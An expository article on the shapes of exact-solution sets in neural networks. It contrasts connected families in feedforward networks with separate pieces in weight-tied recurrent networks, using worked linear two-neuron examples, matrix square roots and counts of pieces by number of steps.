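# Exact solutions in feedforward and recurrent networks: continuous families, separate branches, and which of them gradient descent finds

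## What are the exact solutions of a task, and what shapes can they form?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and if the network is large enough, many fit them perfectly. These perfect settings are the exact solutions of the task. In a space with one axis per weight, each solution is a point, and together the solutions may form one connected surface, several separate surfaces, or a few isolated points.

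Interest in disconnected sets of solutions comes largely from recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of two recurrent neurons and found some solutions along one continuous surface and others in separate regions. This matters in practice to researchers who study how a trained network works, because they want to know whether a second training run would have produced the same mechanism.

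### Weights, loss and training

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum. The sum usually includes a constant, the bias, which counts as one more weight. Common activations are tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A linear neuron outputs the sum itself. Practitioners rarely use networks of linear neurons, but the algebra for these networks is short enough to do by hand. In a feedforward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and numbers pass through the layers once, from input to output.

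The loss measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Unless otherwise stated, it is the sum of the squared differences, so it is never negative and is zero only when every output equals its target. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moving all the weights a small step downhill.

The starting weights are random because neurons that start out identical can stay that way. If two neurons in a layer begin with identical weights, their slopes are identical too, and Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that such neurons stay identical forever in the limit of very small steps. With random weights, two training runs normally start from different points, and they may well end at different ones.

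### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network has a state, one number per neuron, and computes each new state from the previous one using the same set of weights. Running it for three steps is equivalent to running a feedforward network with three layers that all use those weights. Treating the steps as layers is called unrolling, and using the same weights in several layers is called weight tying.

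*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes feedforward and recurrent networks in one general form: a graph of neurons, a list of parameters, and a map that assigns a parameter to every connection. If each connection has its own parameter, the network is an ordinary feedforward one. If several connections share a parameter, their weights are tied. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, also share parameters, but no route from input to output passes through the same parameter twice. In a recurrent network, a signal can pass through the same weight at every step, so the weight enters the output as a power, such as w² after two steps or w¹⁰ after ten. Most of the unusual geometry of recurrent solution sets comes from these powers.

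One can also untie the weights so that each copy varies independently. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on recurrence in vision, describes the result as a feedforward "super-model" that contains the recurrent network as a special case. Conversely, according to *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), a tied network with a linear increase in width can represent any deep network of the same depth. Tying is therefore a restriction at a given width, so a fair comparison of tied and untied networks keeps the width fixed.

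### Counting dimensions

The solution set is the set of all exact solutions of one task for one architecture. Each training example with a single number as its target gives one equation, which requires the network's output on that input to equal the target. A network with n weights and d examples therefore gives d equations in n unknowns. In three-dimensional space, one equation usually leaves a surface and two leave a curve, so we expect the solution set to have dimension n − d. At each exact solution, the weights should be able to begin moving in n − d independent directions while the loss stays at zero.

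Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, turned this expectation into a theorem. Take a network of any architecture whose outputs depend smoothly on its weights, and let it be overparameterised, with more weights than training examples. Then the solution set is generically a smooth surface of dimension n − d, or else empty. (With ℓ numbers in each target, the dimension is n − ℓd.)

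The proof combines the d errors into one map H from the space of weights to a d-dimensional space, so the exact solutions are the points where H is zero. The count is right when zero is a "regular value" of H, meaning that at every exact solution, small changes in the weights can shift the d errors independently. If zero is not a regular value, then by Sard's theorem there are regular values arbitrarily close to zero, and adding one of them to the targets makes the count right. Here, "generically" means "possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data."

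The argument works for both tied and untied weights, and Cooper names the LSTM, a recurrent architecture, among the cases. It does not establish that any exact solution exists. Cooper proved existence with a separate construction for feedforward networks that have a suitable activation and at least as many neurons in the last hidden layer as there are training examples. Whether exact solutions exist for a recurrent network needs a separate argument.

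The shape of the solution set depends on how many of the equations are independent. If two linear neurons in a row learn to send 1 to 1 and 2 to 2, their two weights must satisfy two equations, but the second repeats the first, so the solutions form a curve. Counting both equations would wrongly predict isolated points.

### The smallest case

Suppose those two linear neurons are connected in a row, with weights w₁ and w₂, and the only task is to return 1 for the input 1. The output is then w₁·w₂ and the loss is (w₁·w₂ − 1)². *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss as its toy example of a linear network. The exact solutions satisfy w₁·w₂ = 1 and form a hyperbola with two separate arms, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The hyperbola is one-dimensional because there are two weights and one equation. Any continuous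 path from one arm to the other must pass through w₁ = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss is 1.

If the weights are tied, so that one neuron acts twice, the condition becomes w² = 1 and the only solutions are w = 1 and w = −1. In the plane of w₁ and w₂, the tied networks lie on the diagonal w₁ = w₂, which crosses the hyperbola at these two solutions. Gradient descent then has only two exact solutions to reach, whereas without the tie it can stop anywhere along an arm of the hyperbola, depending on where it starts.

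In any network, tying weights restricts them to the subspace where certain coordinates are equal. The tied solution set is the intersection of this subspace with the untied solution set.

A slice can miss the solution set entirely. If the target is −1, the untied solutions form the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = −1, which lies in the other two quadrants and never meets the diagonal, since no real number has the square −1. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) studies when a random plane hits a solution set. If the set is flat, with dimension k among n weights, a random plane of dimension n − k or more hits it with probability one, and a smaller plane with probability zero, which agrees with the naive count. If the set is curved and bounded, every plane smaller than the whole space has some chance of missing it. These probabilities don't apply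 directly to the diagonal, because it is not a random plane.

When the target is 0, the solutions of w₁·w₂ = 0 are the two coordinate axes, which form a connected cross. Zero is not a regular value here, because the output has zero slope in both weights at the centre of the cross. Changing the target to 0.01 splits the cross into two separate curves. So the tiny change of data that Cooper's theorem allows can change the number of pieces, even though it leaves the dimension unchanged.

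### The same dimension in a different number of pieces

The hyperbola was already in two pieces before the tie. With one more neuron the tie itself does the cutting.

A feedforward network with one input, two linear hidden neurons and one output can return −x for the input x in infinitely many ways. If b₁ and b₂ are the weights into the hidden neurons and a₁ and a₂ are the weights out of them, the solutions are the weights that satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = −1. This is one equation in four weights, so the solutions form a three-dimensional set. The set is connected because (b₁, b₂) can be any point of the plane except the origin, any two such points can be joined by a path that avoids the origin, and the matching values of (a₁, a₂) for each point form a straight line.

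The recurrent version has two linear neurons, each connected to itself and to the other. Neuron 1 receives the input and, after two steps, gives the output. Let p be the weight from neuron 1 to itself, q and r the weights between the neurons, and s the weight from neuron 2 to itself. A signal can return to neuron 1 in two steps by staying there, which contributes p², or by going to neuron 2 and back, which contributes q·r. The exact solutions therefore satisfy p² + q·r = −1, and s can take any value. As in the feedforward network, there are four weights and one equation, so the solution set has dimension three. But here the set is in two separate pieces, because q·r must be −1 or less, so q and r have opposite signs and neither can pass through zero to change sign. In the feedforward network, a₂ and b₂ could change sign while a₁ and b₁ had opposite signs and a product of −1. That is impossible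 in the recurrent network, where a₁ and b₁ are the same weight p and their product p² can't be negative.

Pieces also occur in networks without recurrence. An old example is XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Blum (1989), in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, proved that XOR has a manifold (a smooth surface of some dimension) of exact solutions in networks whose activation is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, then analysed the smallest network that can do the task, which has one hidden neuron, direct connections from the inputs to the output, and seven weights. The four input patterns give four equations, with targets of 0.1 and 0.9 because a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1. The exact solutions form a region of dimension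 three, which matches the count of seven weights minus four equations.

The number of pieces follows from their equations. Inverting the sigmoid at the output, adding the equations for the two "no" patterns, and subtracting those for the two "yes" patterns gives v·D = −8.79, where v is the weight from the hidden neuron to the output and D combines the hidden neuron's responses to the four patterns. D depends only on the three weights into the hidden neuron, and it is zero on three planes in the space of those weights. There are no solutions on these planes, because the equation becomes 0 = −8.79. Everywhere else, each choice of the three weights determines the other four uniquely. The three planes meet at a single point and divide the space into eight regions, so this feedforward solution set consists of eight separate three-dimensional pieces.

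### Weight symmetries

Some pieces of the solution set are copies of others, related by a weight symmetry, which is a change of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known kinds. The simplest is renumbering, which swaps two neurons of a layer together with all their incoming and outgoing weights. Tanh networks also allow sign flips, which reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron and leave the output unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). ReLU networks allow rescaling, which multiplies the weights into a neuron by a positive number α and divides the weights out of it by α.

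Renumbering neurons or flipping signs puts copies of a solution elsewhere in weight space without creating a continuous path to them. Şimşek and colleagues consider networks with no surplus neurons and only one exact solution up to renumbering. A hidden layer of r neurons then gives r! isolated solutions, or 24 for four neurons. Rescaling changes the weights gradually, so it extends each solution into a continuous family. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that renumbering works for any activation, whereas continuous rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh. A continuous family in a tanh network must therefore have another source, such as redundant neurons or too few examples to determine the weights.

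Tying weights across time steps removes symmetries as well as solutions. In an unrolled network without ties, one could rescale a neuron's copies at steps 1 and 2 by different factors. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that in a recurrent ReLU network the factor must be the same at every step. The weight from neuron k to neuron j is then multiplied by αⱼ/αₖ, and a neuron's weight onto itself does not change. On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, moving along an arm rescales w₁ to α·w₁ and w₂ to w₂/α. Keeping the two weights equal requires α = 1/α, so α can only be 1 or −1. The only remaining symmetry that changes the weights is the sign flip between the solutions +1 and −1.

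### Agreement everywhere and agreement on the training data

Two exact solutions connected by a weight symmetry compute the same function on every input, whereas exact solutions in general need only agree on the training examples. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these cases as functional and data-dependent symmetries. The number of pieces in the solution set doesn't determine which case applies. In the small XOR network, reversing the signs of the hidden neuron's weights and correcting the output bias preserves the function. This symmetry groups the eight pieces into four mirror pairs, so solutions on different pieces can compute the same function. Apart from these mirror images, no two exact solutions of that network agree on all inputs, even if they are close together on the same piece.

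Such differences can be large. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR from random starting weights, with inputs of −1 and 1. Of these, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². They fell into six types, counting networks as the same if they differed only by renumbering or rescaling their hidden neurons. Strictly, none of the networks is an exact solution, because the logistic loss used in training approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. The idealised forms of the six types would be exact solutions under a squared loss with suitable targets. All six give the same outputs on the four training inputs. The most common type computes 1/√2 − |x₁ + x₂|/√2, and the next most common computes |x₂ − x₁|/√2 − 1/√2. At the midpoint (0, 0), which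 was not in the training set, the first outputs 1/√2, meaning yes, and the second outputs −1/√2, meaning no.

In a recurrent network, solutions can also produce the same output for every input but compute it differently. A tied weight of +1 or −1 returns any number unchanged after two steps. The state stays constant with +1 but changes sign at each step with −1, so the outputs would differ after a third step.

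## How can one task give a single surface without recurrence and separate pieces with it?

In a supplement to their paper, Turner and colleagues study a network small enough to solve by hand. They replace the tanh neurons with linear ones and use discrete time steps. The network has two neurons and starts in the state (1, 0), so neuron 1 has the value 1 and neuron 2 the value 0. Each step multiplies the state by a 2×2 weight matrix W. The task is to reach the state (0, 1) after n steps. The loss depends only on the final state, so it doesn't constrain the states in between.

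The first column of a matrix is the vector to which the matrix sends (1, 0), and the second column is the vector to which it sends (0, 1). Applying W n times has the same effect as applying the matrix Wⁿ once. Call this matrix A, the end-to-end matrix. The task requires the first column of A to be (0, 1) and puts no condition on the second column, so

A = [0, A₁₂; 1, A₂₂],

where the semicolon separates the rows and A₁₂ and A₂₂ can be any numbers.

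Turner and colleagues divide the task into a feedforward problem, finding a suitable A, and a recurrent problem, finding a W with Wⁿ = A. The feedforward problem is already solved, because every choice of A₁₂ and A₂₂ works. If n = 1, then W is A itself, and the solution set is a plane in which a straight line of exact solutions joins any two points. With more steps, the network must produce A by applying the same W n times. Some matrices A have no such W, and others have several. The matrices W that give the same A are the branches above that A.

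### Square roots of a matrix

For n = 2, W has to be a square root of A. How many real square roots A has depends on its eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which a matrix multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. A 2×2 matrix has two eigenvalues, which may coincide or be complex. Their sum is the trace, the sum of the two diagonal entries, and their product is the determinant. Here A has trace A₂₂ and determinant −A₁₂, so its eigenvalues are

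(A₂₂ ± √(A₂₂² + 4A₁₂)) / 2.

Squaring W squares its eigenvalues. If A has two different positive eigenvalues, W can have the positive or negative square root of each, which gives four matrices. If the eigenvalues of A are a complex conjugate pair, those of W must be too, because W is real. Choosing a square root for one eigenvalue then determines the other, so there are only two matrices, W and −W.

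If A has a negative eigenvalue −b², no real matrix W satisfies W² = A. W would need an imaginary eigenvalue, and because it is a real 2×2 matrix, its eigenvalues would have to be ib and −ib. Both square to −b², so W² would be −b² times the identity matrix. But A has a 1 in its lower left corner, so it can't be a multiple of the identity.

For nonsingular A (A₁₂ ≠ 0), Turner and colleagues take the number of real square roots from Higham's *Computing real square roots of a real matrix* (1987). If A has no negative eigenvalues, it has 2^(r+c) real roots, where r is the number of real eigenvalues and c the number of complex pairs. The plane of possible end-to-end matrices, with the two free entries as coordinates, divides as follows.

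| Free entries of A | Eigenvalues of A | Real square roots |
|---|---|---|
| A₁₂ < 0 and A₂₂ > 2√(−A₁₂) | two different positive numbers | 4 |
| A₁₂ < 0 and A₂₂ between −2√(−A₁₂) and 2√(−A₁₂) | a complex pair | 2 |
| A₁₂ < 0 and A₂₂ < −2√(−A₁₂) | two different negative numbers | 0 |
| A₁₂ > 0 | one positive, one negative | 0 |

The last row excludes half the plane because the determinant of W² is the square of the determinant of W, so it can't be negative. A matrix with a negative determinant reverses orientation, as a mirror does, and no real matrix does that when applied twice.

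The matrix A = [0, −4; 1, 5] has eigenvalues 1 and 4. Two of its square roots are [2/3, −4/3; 1/3, 7/3], with eigenvalues 1 and 2, and [−2, −4; 1, 3], with eigenvalues −1 and 2. The other two are the negatives of these. The first matrix takes the state from (1, 0) through (2/3, 1/3) to (0, 1), and the second takes it through (−2, 1) to the same end state. Because both matrices square to A, they agree after two steps from any starting state.

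In a numerical check reported in the supplement, gradient descent from random weights found recurrent solutions in the regions where real roots exist. Turner and colleagues conclude that the recurrent problem has two kinds of freedom, the choice of A and the choice of a branch for that A: "While the first mode is continuous in nature, the second mode is disjoint."

### Where the branches meet

The four square roots of [0, −4; 1, 5] are isolated from one another as long as A stays fixed. But training doesn't fix A, because any A with the right first column gives zero loss. As A varies over the four-root region, each root traces out a sheet of solutions, and two sheets may meet elsewhere. The sheets meet on the line A₁₂ = 0, which Turner and colleagues leave out by restricting their derivation to nonsingular A.

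To see this, describe each solution by the trace τ and determinant δ of W instead of by A. Multiplying out W² gives two conditions:

- W₂₁·τ = 1, from the lower left entry
- W₁₁² + W₁₂W₂₁ = 0, from the upper left entry

The first condition gives W₂₁ = 1/τ. The determinant is δ = W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁, and by the second condition this equals W₁₁W₂₂ + W₁₁², or W₁₁·τ. So W₁₁ = δ/τ, and the remaining entries follow:

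W = [δ/τ, −δ²/τ; 1/τ, τ − δ/τ].

The solutions correspond one-to-one with the pairs (τ, δ) where τ ≠ 0, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions. The solution set is therefore topologically the same as a plane with the line τ = 0 removed, so it has two separate pieces, one with τ > 0 and one with τ < 0.

Each piece contains two of the four sheets. Squaring W gives A₁₂ = −δ² and A₂₂ = τ² − 2δ, so a given A leaves two signs to choose, first in δ = ±√(−A₁₂) and then in τ = ±√(A₂₂ + 2δ). The sign of τ determines which piece W is in. Within a piece, δ can change sign by passing through zero, where A₁₂ is also zero and two branches merge.

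The two square roots in the example have (τ, δ) = (3, 2) and (1, −2). The trace stays positive along the straight line between these pairs, so every point on the line is an exact solution. Halfway, at (2, 0), the matrix is W = [0, 0; 1/2, 2], and applying it twice takes (1, 0) to (0, 1/2) and then to (0, 1). The end-to-end matrix changes along the line from [0, −4; 1, 5] to [0, 0; 1, 4] and back, but the loss stays at zero. Two branches above the same A can therefore belong to the same piece.

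At the other edge of the four-root region, A₂₂ falls to 2√(−A₁₂). On the two sheets with negative δ, τ² equals A₂₂ − 2√(−A₁₂) and shrinks to zero, so the weight W₂₁ = 1/τ grows without limit and these sheets never reach the edge. The two sheets with positive δ continue across it and become the two branches of the next region. "Disjoint" therefore correctly describes the roots of one nonsingular A, but the four sheets together form only two separate pieces.

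No path of exact solutions connects the two pieces, because τ would have to pass through zero. At τ = 0, W² is −δ times the identity, so the final state is (−δ, 0) and the loss is δ² + 1, which is at least 1. A path between the pieces can keep the loss from exceeding 1 by shrinking all the weights of one solution to zero and then growing those of a solution in the other piece. Multiplying a solution by a factor c between 0 and 1 changes the final state to (0, c²), which gives a loss of (1 − c²)².

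Solutions in the same piece can work quite differently. At τ = 1 and δ = 0, the matrix is [0, 0; 1, 1], which moves the state to (0, 1) in one step and holds it there. At τ = √2 and δ = 1, the matrix is a 45° rotation, which moves the state to (0, 1) in two steps and then keeps rotating it. Both solutions are in the piece with positive trace, and a straight line of exact solutions connects their (τ, δ) pairs.

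### Counting the pieces for n steps

Turner and colleagues derive only the two-step case in full, but the description by trace and determinant works for any number of steps. It relies on the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which for a 2×2 matrix reads W² = τW − δI, where I is the identity matrix. With this equation one can replace W² wherever it occurs, so every power of W reduces to a multiple of W plus a multiple of I. To keep track of the multiples, define

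U(−1) = 0, U(0) = 1, and U(k) = τU(k−1) − δU(k−2).

Then

Wⁿ = U(n−1)·W − δU(n−2)·I.

The formula holds for n = 1. If it holds for n, multiplying both sides by W and applying Cayley–Hamilton again proves it for n + 1. *The determinant, spectral properties, and inverse of a tridiagonal k-Toeplitz matrix* (Brox and Albuquerque, 2021) proves the formula this way for matrices over any commutative ring.

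The first column of Wⁿ must be (0, 1). Its lower entry gives U(n−1)·W₂₁ = 1 and its upper entry gives U(n−1)·W₁₁ = δU(n−2). Hence

W₂₁ = 1/U(n−1) and W₁₁ = δU(n−2)/U(n−1).

The trace then fixes W₂₂ = τ − W₁₁, and the determinant fixes W₁₂ = (W₁₁W₂₂ − δ)/W₂₁. If U(n−1) is zero, there is no solution, because zero times W₂₁ can't equal 1. So for every n, the solution set is a copy of the (τ, δ) plane without the curve U(n−1) = 0. It is always two-dimensional, as for n = 1, but the number of pieces depends on how the curve divides the plane.

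| Steps n | U(n−1) | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | τ | 2 |
| 3 | τ² − δ | 2 |
| 4 | τ(τ² − 2δ) | 4 |
| 5 | τ⁴ − 3τ²δ + δ² | 4 |
| 6 | τ(τ² − δ)(τ² − 3δ) | 6 |

For n steps, there are n pieces when n is even, and n − 1 when n is odd and at least 3. For three steps, the missing curve is the parabola δ = τ², which leaves one piece inside it and one outside. For four steps, it is a parabola together with the vertical axis, which leaves two pieces inside the parabola and two outside.

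The eigenvalues of W show where the curve lies. Suppose first that they are a complex pair, r(cos φ ± i sin φ), with r > 0 and φ between 0° and 180°. In suitable coordinates, which may be skewed, each step turns the state through the angle φ and multiplies its length by r. If the total angle after n steps, nφ, is a whole number of half turns, the state is back on the line through the origin and (1, 0), so it can't be at (0, 1). The forbidden angles are therefore 180°/n, 2·180°/n and so on up to (n−1)·180°/n.

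Since τ = 2r cos φ and δ = r², each forbidden angle φ gives the curve τ = 2√δ·cos φ, which is half a parabola, or half a line if φ is 90°. Each curve runs from the origin of the (τ, δ) plane to infinity, and the n − 1 curves meet only at the origin. Brox and Albuquerque write U(n−1) as a power of √δ times a Chebyshev polynomial of the second kind evaluated at τ/(2√δ), and the zeros of that polynomial are the cosines of the same forbidden angles.

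Brox and Albuquerque also give the form U(n−1) = (λ₂ⁿ − λ₁ⁿ)/(λ₂ − λ₁) for two different eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. If the eigenvalues are real, this is zero only when λ₂ = −λ₁ and n is even, so an even n adds one more forbidden curve, the half-line with τ = 0 and δ < 0. A repeated eigenvalue λ adds nothing new, because U(n−1) is then nλⁿ⁻¹, which for n ≥ 2 is zero only at the origin. In total, n curves leave the origin when n is even, and n − 1 when n is odd. If there are at least two curves, they divide the plane into as many regions as there are curves.

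The matrix [0, 1; 1, 0], which swaps the two neurons, explains the difference between odd and even n. It takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then back to (1, 0), so it solves the task for every odd n and for no even n. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so its trace is 0 and its determinant is −1, which puts it on the extra half-line. For odd n it connects solutions with positive trace to solutions with negative trace, a connection that is missing for even n.

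### One piece for each range of angles

Most pieces contain only networks whose eigenvalue angle lies between two neighbouring forbidden values. The lowest range of angles, below 180°/n, and the highest, above (n−1)·180°/n, are exceptions because they connect to networks with real eigenvalues. For even n, these two ranges belong to different pieces, but for odd n, solutions such as the swap join them into one.

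Pure rotations make the ranges easy to picture. For four steps, the forbidden angles are 45°, 90° and 135°. A rotation solves the task if four turns take (1, 0), at 0°, to (0, 1), at 90°. Turning 22.5° anticlockwise at each step does this. So does turning 67.5° clockwise, which adds up to 270° clockwise and ends at the same point. Two larger rotations also work, so there are four in all, one in each piece. The table lists the direction of the state after each step, measured anticlockwise.

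| Turn at each step | Eigenvalue angle | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5° anticlockwise | 22.5° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
| 67.5° clockwise | 67.5° | 292.5° | 225° | 157.5° | 90° |
| 112.5° anticlockwise | 112.5° | 112.5° | 225° | 337.5° | 90° |
| 157.5° clockwise | 157.5° | 202.5° | 45° | 247.5° | 90° |

At steps 1 and 3 all four networks are in different states. At step 2 they coincide in pairs, two at 45° and two at 225°, and at step 4 they all coincide. All four have the same end-to-end matrix, a quarter turn, so they are four branches above a single A. Unlike in the two-step example, each branch belongs to a different piece. Training on more starting states, with the quarter turn as the target, would not separate the networks, because they agree at step 4 from every start. A target at step 5 would separate them, because the four states are then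 at 112.5°, 22.5°, 202.5° and 292.5°.

With three steps, three rotations solve the task: 30° anticlockwise, 90° clockwise and 150° anticlockwise. The forbidden angles are 60° and 120°, so the second rotation is in a piece of its own. The other two share a piece, and a path of exact solutions between them can pass through the swap.

Engineers face a similar ambiguity when they sample a moving system too rarely. Yue, Thunberg and colleagues (2016), in *System Aliasing in Dynamic Network Reconstruction*, call it system aliasing. They study when regular samples of a continuous-time linear system determine the matrix that governs it. With widely spaced samples, several matrices can produce exactly the same data, even if they connect the variables differently. The standard method, the principal matrix logarithm, recovers the matrix only if no eigenvalue rotates the state by more than half a turn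 between samples.

The recurrent network is sampled only once, at its final state, n steps after the start. Half a turn in n steps is 180°/n per step, the first forbidden angle. Yue and colleagues also prove that a system and the alias found by the standard method still agree at whole multiples of the original sampling interval but disagree at all other intervals. Similarly, the four rotations agree again at steps 8 and 12 but not at step 5.

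The number of pieces becomes infinite in continuous time, when a linear two-neuron network moves smoothly from (1, 0) at time 0 and must be at (0, 1) at time T. The forbidden cases are those in which the eigenvalues turn the state through a whole number of half turns by time T. That number has no upper limit because a smooth motion can turn arbitrarily fast, whereas in discrete time a turn of more than 180° per step is the same as a smaller turn the other way. The nonlinear network in the main part of Turner and colleagues' paper also runs in continuous time, with T = 10, but its tanh neurons limit how far this linear count applies to it.

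### The same task without the tie

The feedforward network does the same task, but each of its n layers has its own matrix, W₁ to Wₙ. For n = 1 the two networks are identical, and for every larger n the feedforward solution set is still connected.

The state starts at v₀ = (1, 0), is vₖ after layer k, and must end at vₙ = (0, 1). The states in between can be any nonzero vectors. They can't be zero because a linear layer sends zero to zero, which would put the target out of reach. Once these states are chosen, layer k only has to send vₖ₋₁ to vₖ. That gives two equations for its four weights, so the suitable matrices for each layer form a plane.

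Any two solutions are then joined by a path in three stages:

1. Slide each layer within its plane to the matrix that sends vₖ₋₁ to vₖ and everything perpendicular to vₖ₋₁ to zero.
2. Move the intermediate states from their positions in the first solution to those in the second, going around the origin where necessary, and let the matrices follow.
3. Slide each layer within its new plane to the matrix of the second solution.

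The output stays at (0, 1) throughout. The solution set has dimension 4n − 2, as one expects from 4n weights and two equations.

With two steps, there is only one intermediate state, v₁ = (a, b). In the feedforward network, v₁ can be any point of the plane except the origin. In the recurrent network, it can't be anywhere on the horizontal axis. If b = 0, the first step multiplies the starting state by a, and the second step, which uses the same matrix, multiplies it by a again. The final state is then (a², 0), still on the axis, so it misses the target. Any v₁ off the axis is possible, with τ = 1/b and δ = a/b. Removing the origin leaves the plane connected, but removing the axis cuts it in two, so the recurrent solution set has one piece where the first step goes above the axis and another where it goes below.

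The feedforward set is connected partly because the task leaves the second column of A free. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, count the pieces when the whole end-to-end matrix A of a linear network is fixed. For n layers of two neurons, their theorem gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ pieces if A is nonsingular and one piece if A is singular. When A is nonsingular, every layer must have a nonzero determinant, so no layer's determinant can change sign along a continuous path of solutions. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, find the same number for square layers trained on enough independent examples to determine A.

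With (1, 0) as the only training input, A can become singular as A₁₂ passes through zero, and the 2ⁿ⁻¹ pieces meet there. The branches of the two-step recurrent network also meet at singular A, but only in pairs whose traces have the same sign. The separation in this example thus requires that the network reuse its matrix and that the loss not depend on the intermediate states.

### Fixing a state on the way

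Suppose the loss also includes the state after the first of the two steps, with a target (a, b) that is off the horizontal axis. W must then send (1, 0) to (a, b) and (a, b) to (0, 1). These are two vectors in different directions, and a 2×2 matrix is completely determined by where it sends two such vectors. The only solution is

W = [a, −a²/b; b, 1/b − a].

Adding one target reduces the recurrent network's solution set from two infinite pieces to a single point. In the feedforward network, the same target still leaves a plane of possible matrices for each layer, because each layer has to map only one vector correctly. The solution set drops from six dimensions to four and stays connected.

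Fixing the first state is not always enough when there are more steps. In the three-step task, let the target after step 1 already be (0, 1). Three matrices satisfy both conditions:

- [0, 1; 1, 0] swaps the neurons, so the state returns to (1, 0) at step 2 and is at (0, 1) again at step 3.
- [0, 0; 1, 1] holds the state at (0, 1) from step 1 onward.
- [0, 0; 1, −1] reverses the state at every step after the first, so it is at (0, −1) at step 2.

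These solutions all lie in the same piece of the original three-step set, but the extra target removes the paths between them and leaves three isolated points. Adding a target at step 2 would select one of the three. In general, if the state at step 1 is off the axis, the states at steps 1 and 2 determine W for a task of any length. If those states are chosen wrongly, however, that W may not reach (0, 1) at the end.

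Turner and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their larger networks. They conjecture that the tasks on which other researchers found one universal solution require an informative output at every moment, while their own tasks require one only at the end of a trial. The linear example supports the idea that targets at intermediate steps rule out alternative solutions, but its targets fix the complete state. In a larger network, the loss usually depends on an output computed from many neurons, and different internal states can give the same output.

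## When are recurrent solutions isolated points, and when do they form families?

The two-neuron task constrained only the first column of the end-to-end matrix A, and its continuous families arose because the second column was free. Suppose the training data also include the starting state (0, 1), with its own target after two steps. The two targets are the columns of A, so the network must satisfy W² = A for a fixed matrix A. This gives four equations in four weights, so we expect isolated solutions from counting dimensions.

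### Square roots of a fixed matrix

For most matrices the prediction holds. For example, the only square roots of the diagonal matrix A = diag(4, 1) are diag(2, 1), diag(2, −1) and their negatives. The formulas in Anghel's *Square Roots of Real 2 × 2 Matrices* (2013) give these roots as ±(A + 2I)/3 and ±(A − 2I), so all four are polynomials in A, meaning combinations of A, its powers and the identity. Higham's number 2^(r+c) counts only roots of this kind. The earlier task had no others because its A was never a multiple of the identity.

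If A is the identity, the polynomial roots are I and −I, but the swap [0, 1; 1, 0] also squares to the identity, and so does every reflection. According to *What Is a Matrix Square Root?* (2020), roots that are not polynomials in A arise when A has a repeated eigenvalue and W takes a different square root for each copy. Here the repeated eigenvalue is 1, and W has the eigenvalues 1 and −1. Its trace is then 0 and its determinant −1, so

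W₂₂ = −W₁₁ and W₁₁² + W₁₂W₂₁ = 1.

With W₁₁, W₁₂ and W₂₁ as axes, these roots form a single connected two-dimensional surface, a hyperboloid shaped like a cooling tower. The roots I and −I have traces 2 and −2 rather than 0, so they are isolated solutions of the same task.

The 2 × 2 matrix −I has real square roots even though its eigenvalues are negative. Dolcetti and Pertici (2020) recall in *Real Square Roots of Matrices* that a nonsingular diagonalisable matrix has a real square root exactly when each negative eigenvalue occurs an even number of times. −I has the eigenvalue −1 twice, and the two copies can come from the pair i and −i. For example, a quarter turn is a square root of −I, which is a half turn. The roots satisfy W₂₂ = −W₁₁ and W₁₁² + W₁₂W₂₁ = −1. The second equation also split the solutions of the two-neuron network that returns −x. Here it again gives two separate surfaces,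 one containing the clockwise quarter turn and the other the anticlockwise one, so none of the roots is isolated.

These families come from changes of coordinates. If W² = A and P is an invertible matrix with PA = AP, then PWP⁻¹ is also a square root of A, because its square is PAP⁻¹ = A. If W is a polynomial in A, it commutes with P too, so PWP⁻¹ = W. Only diagonal matrices commute with diag(4, 1), and they leave all four of its roots unchanged. Every matrix commutes with the identity, so P can turn the swap matrix into any root on the hyperboloid. Scott (2016) points out in *On square-rooting matrices* that, among 2×2 matrices, only multiples of the identity have infinitely many square roots.

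The same thing happens with more steps. The count of pieces for two neurons excluded certain curves because a network on them sends (1, 0) to a multiple of itself after n steps. On those curves, apart from the origin, Wⁿ is a nonzero multiple of the identity, so the networks that failed the earlier task form families here. If four steps must give the identity, the solutions are the isolated points I and −I, one surface of matrices with eigenvalues 1 and −1, and two surfaces of matrices that each have both i and −i as eigenvalues.

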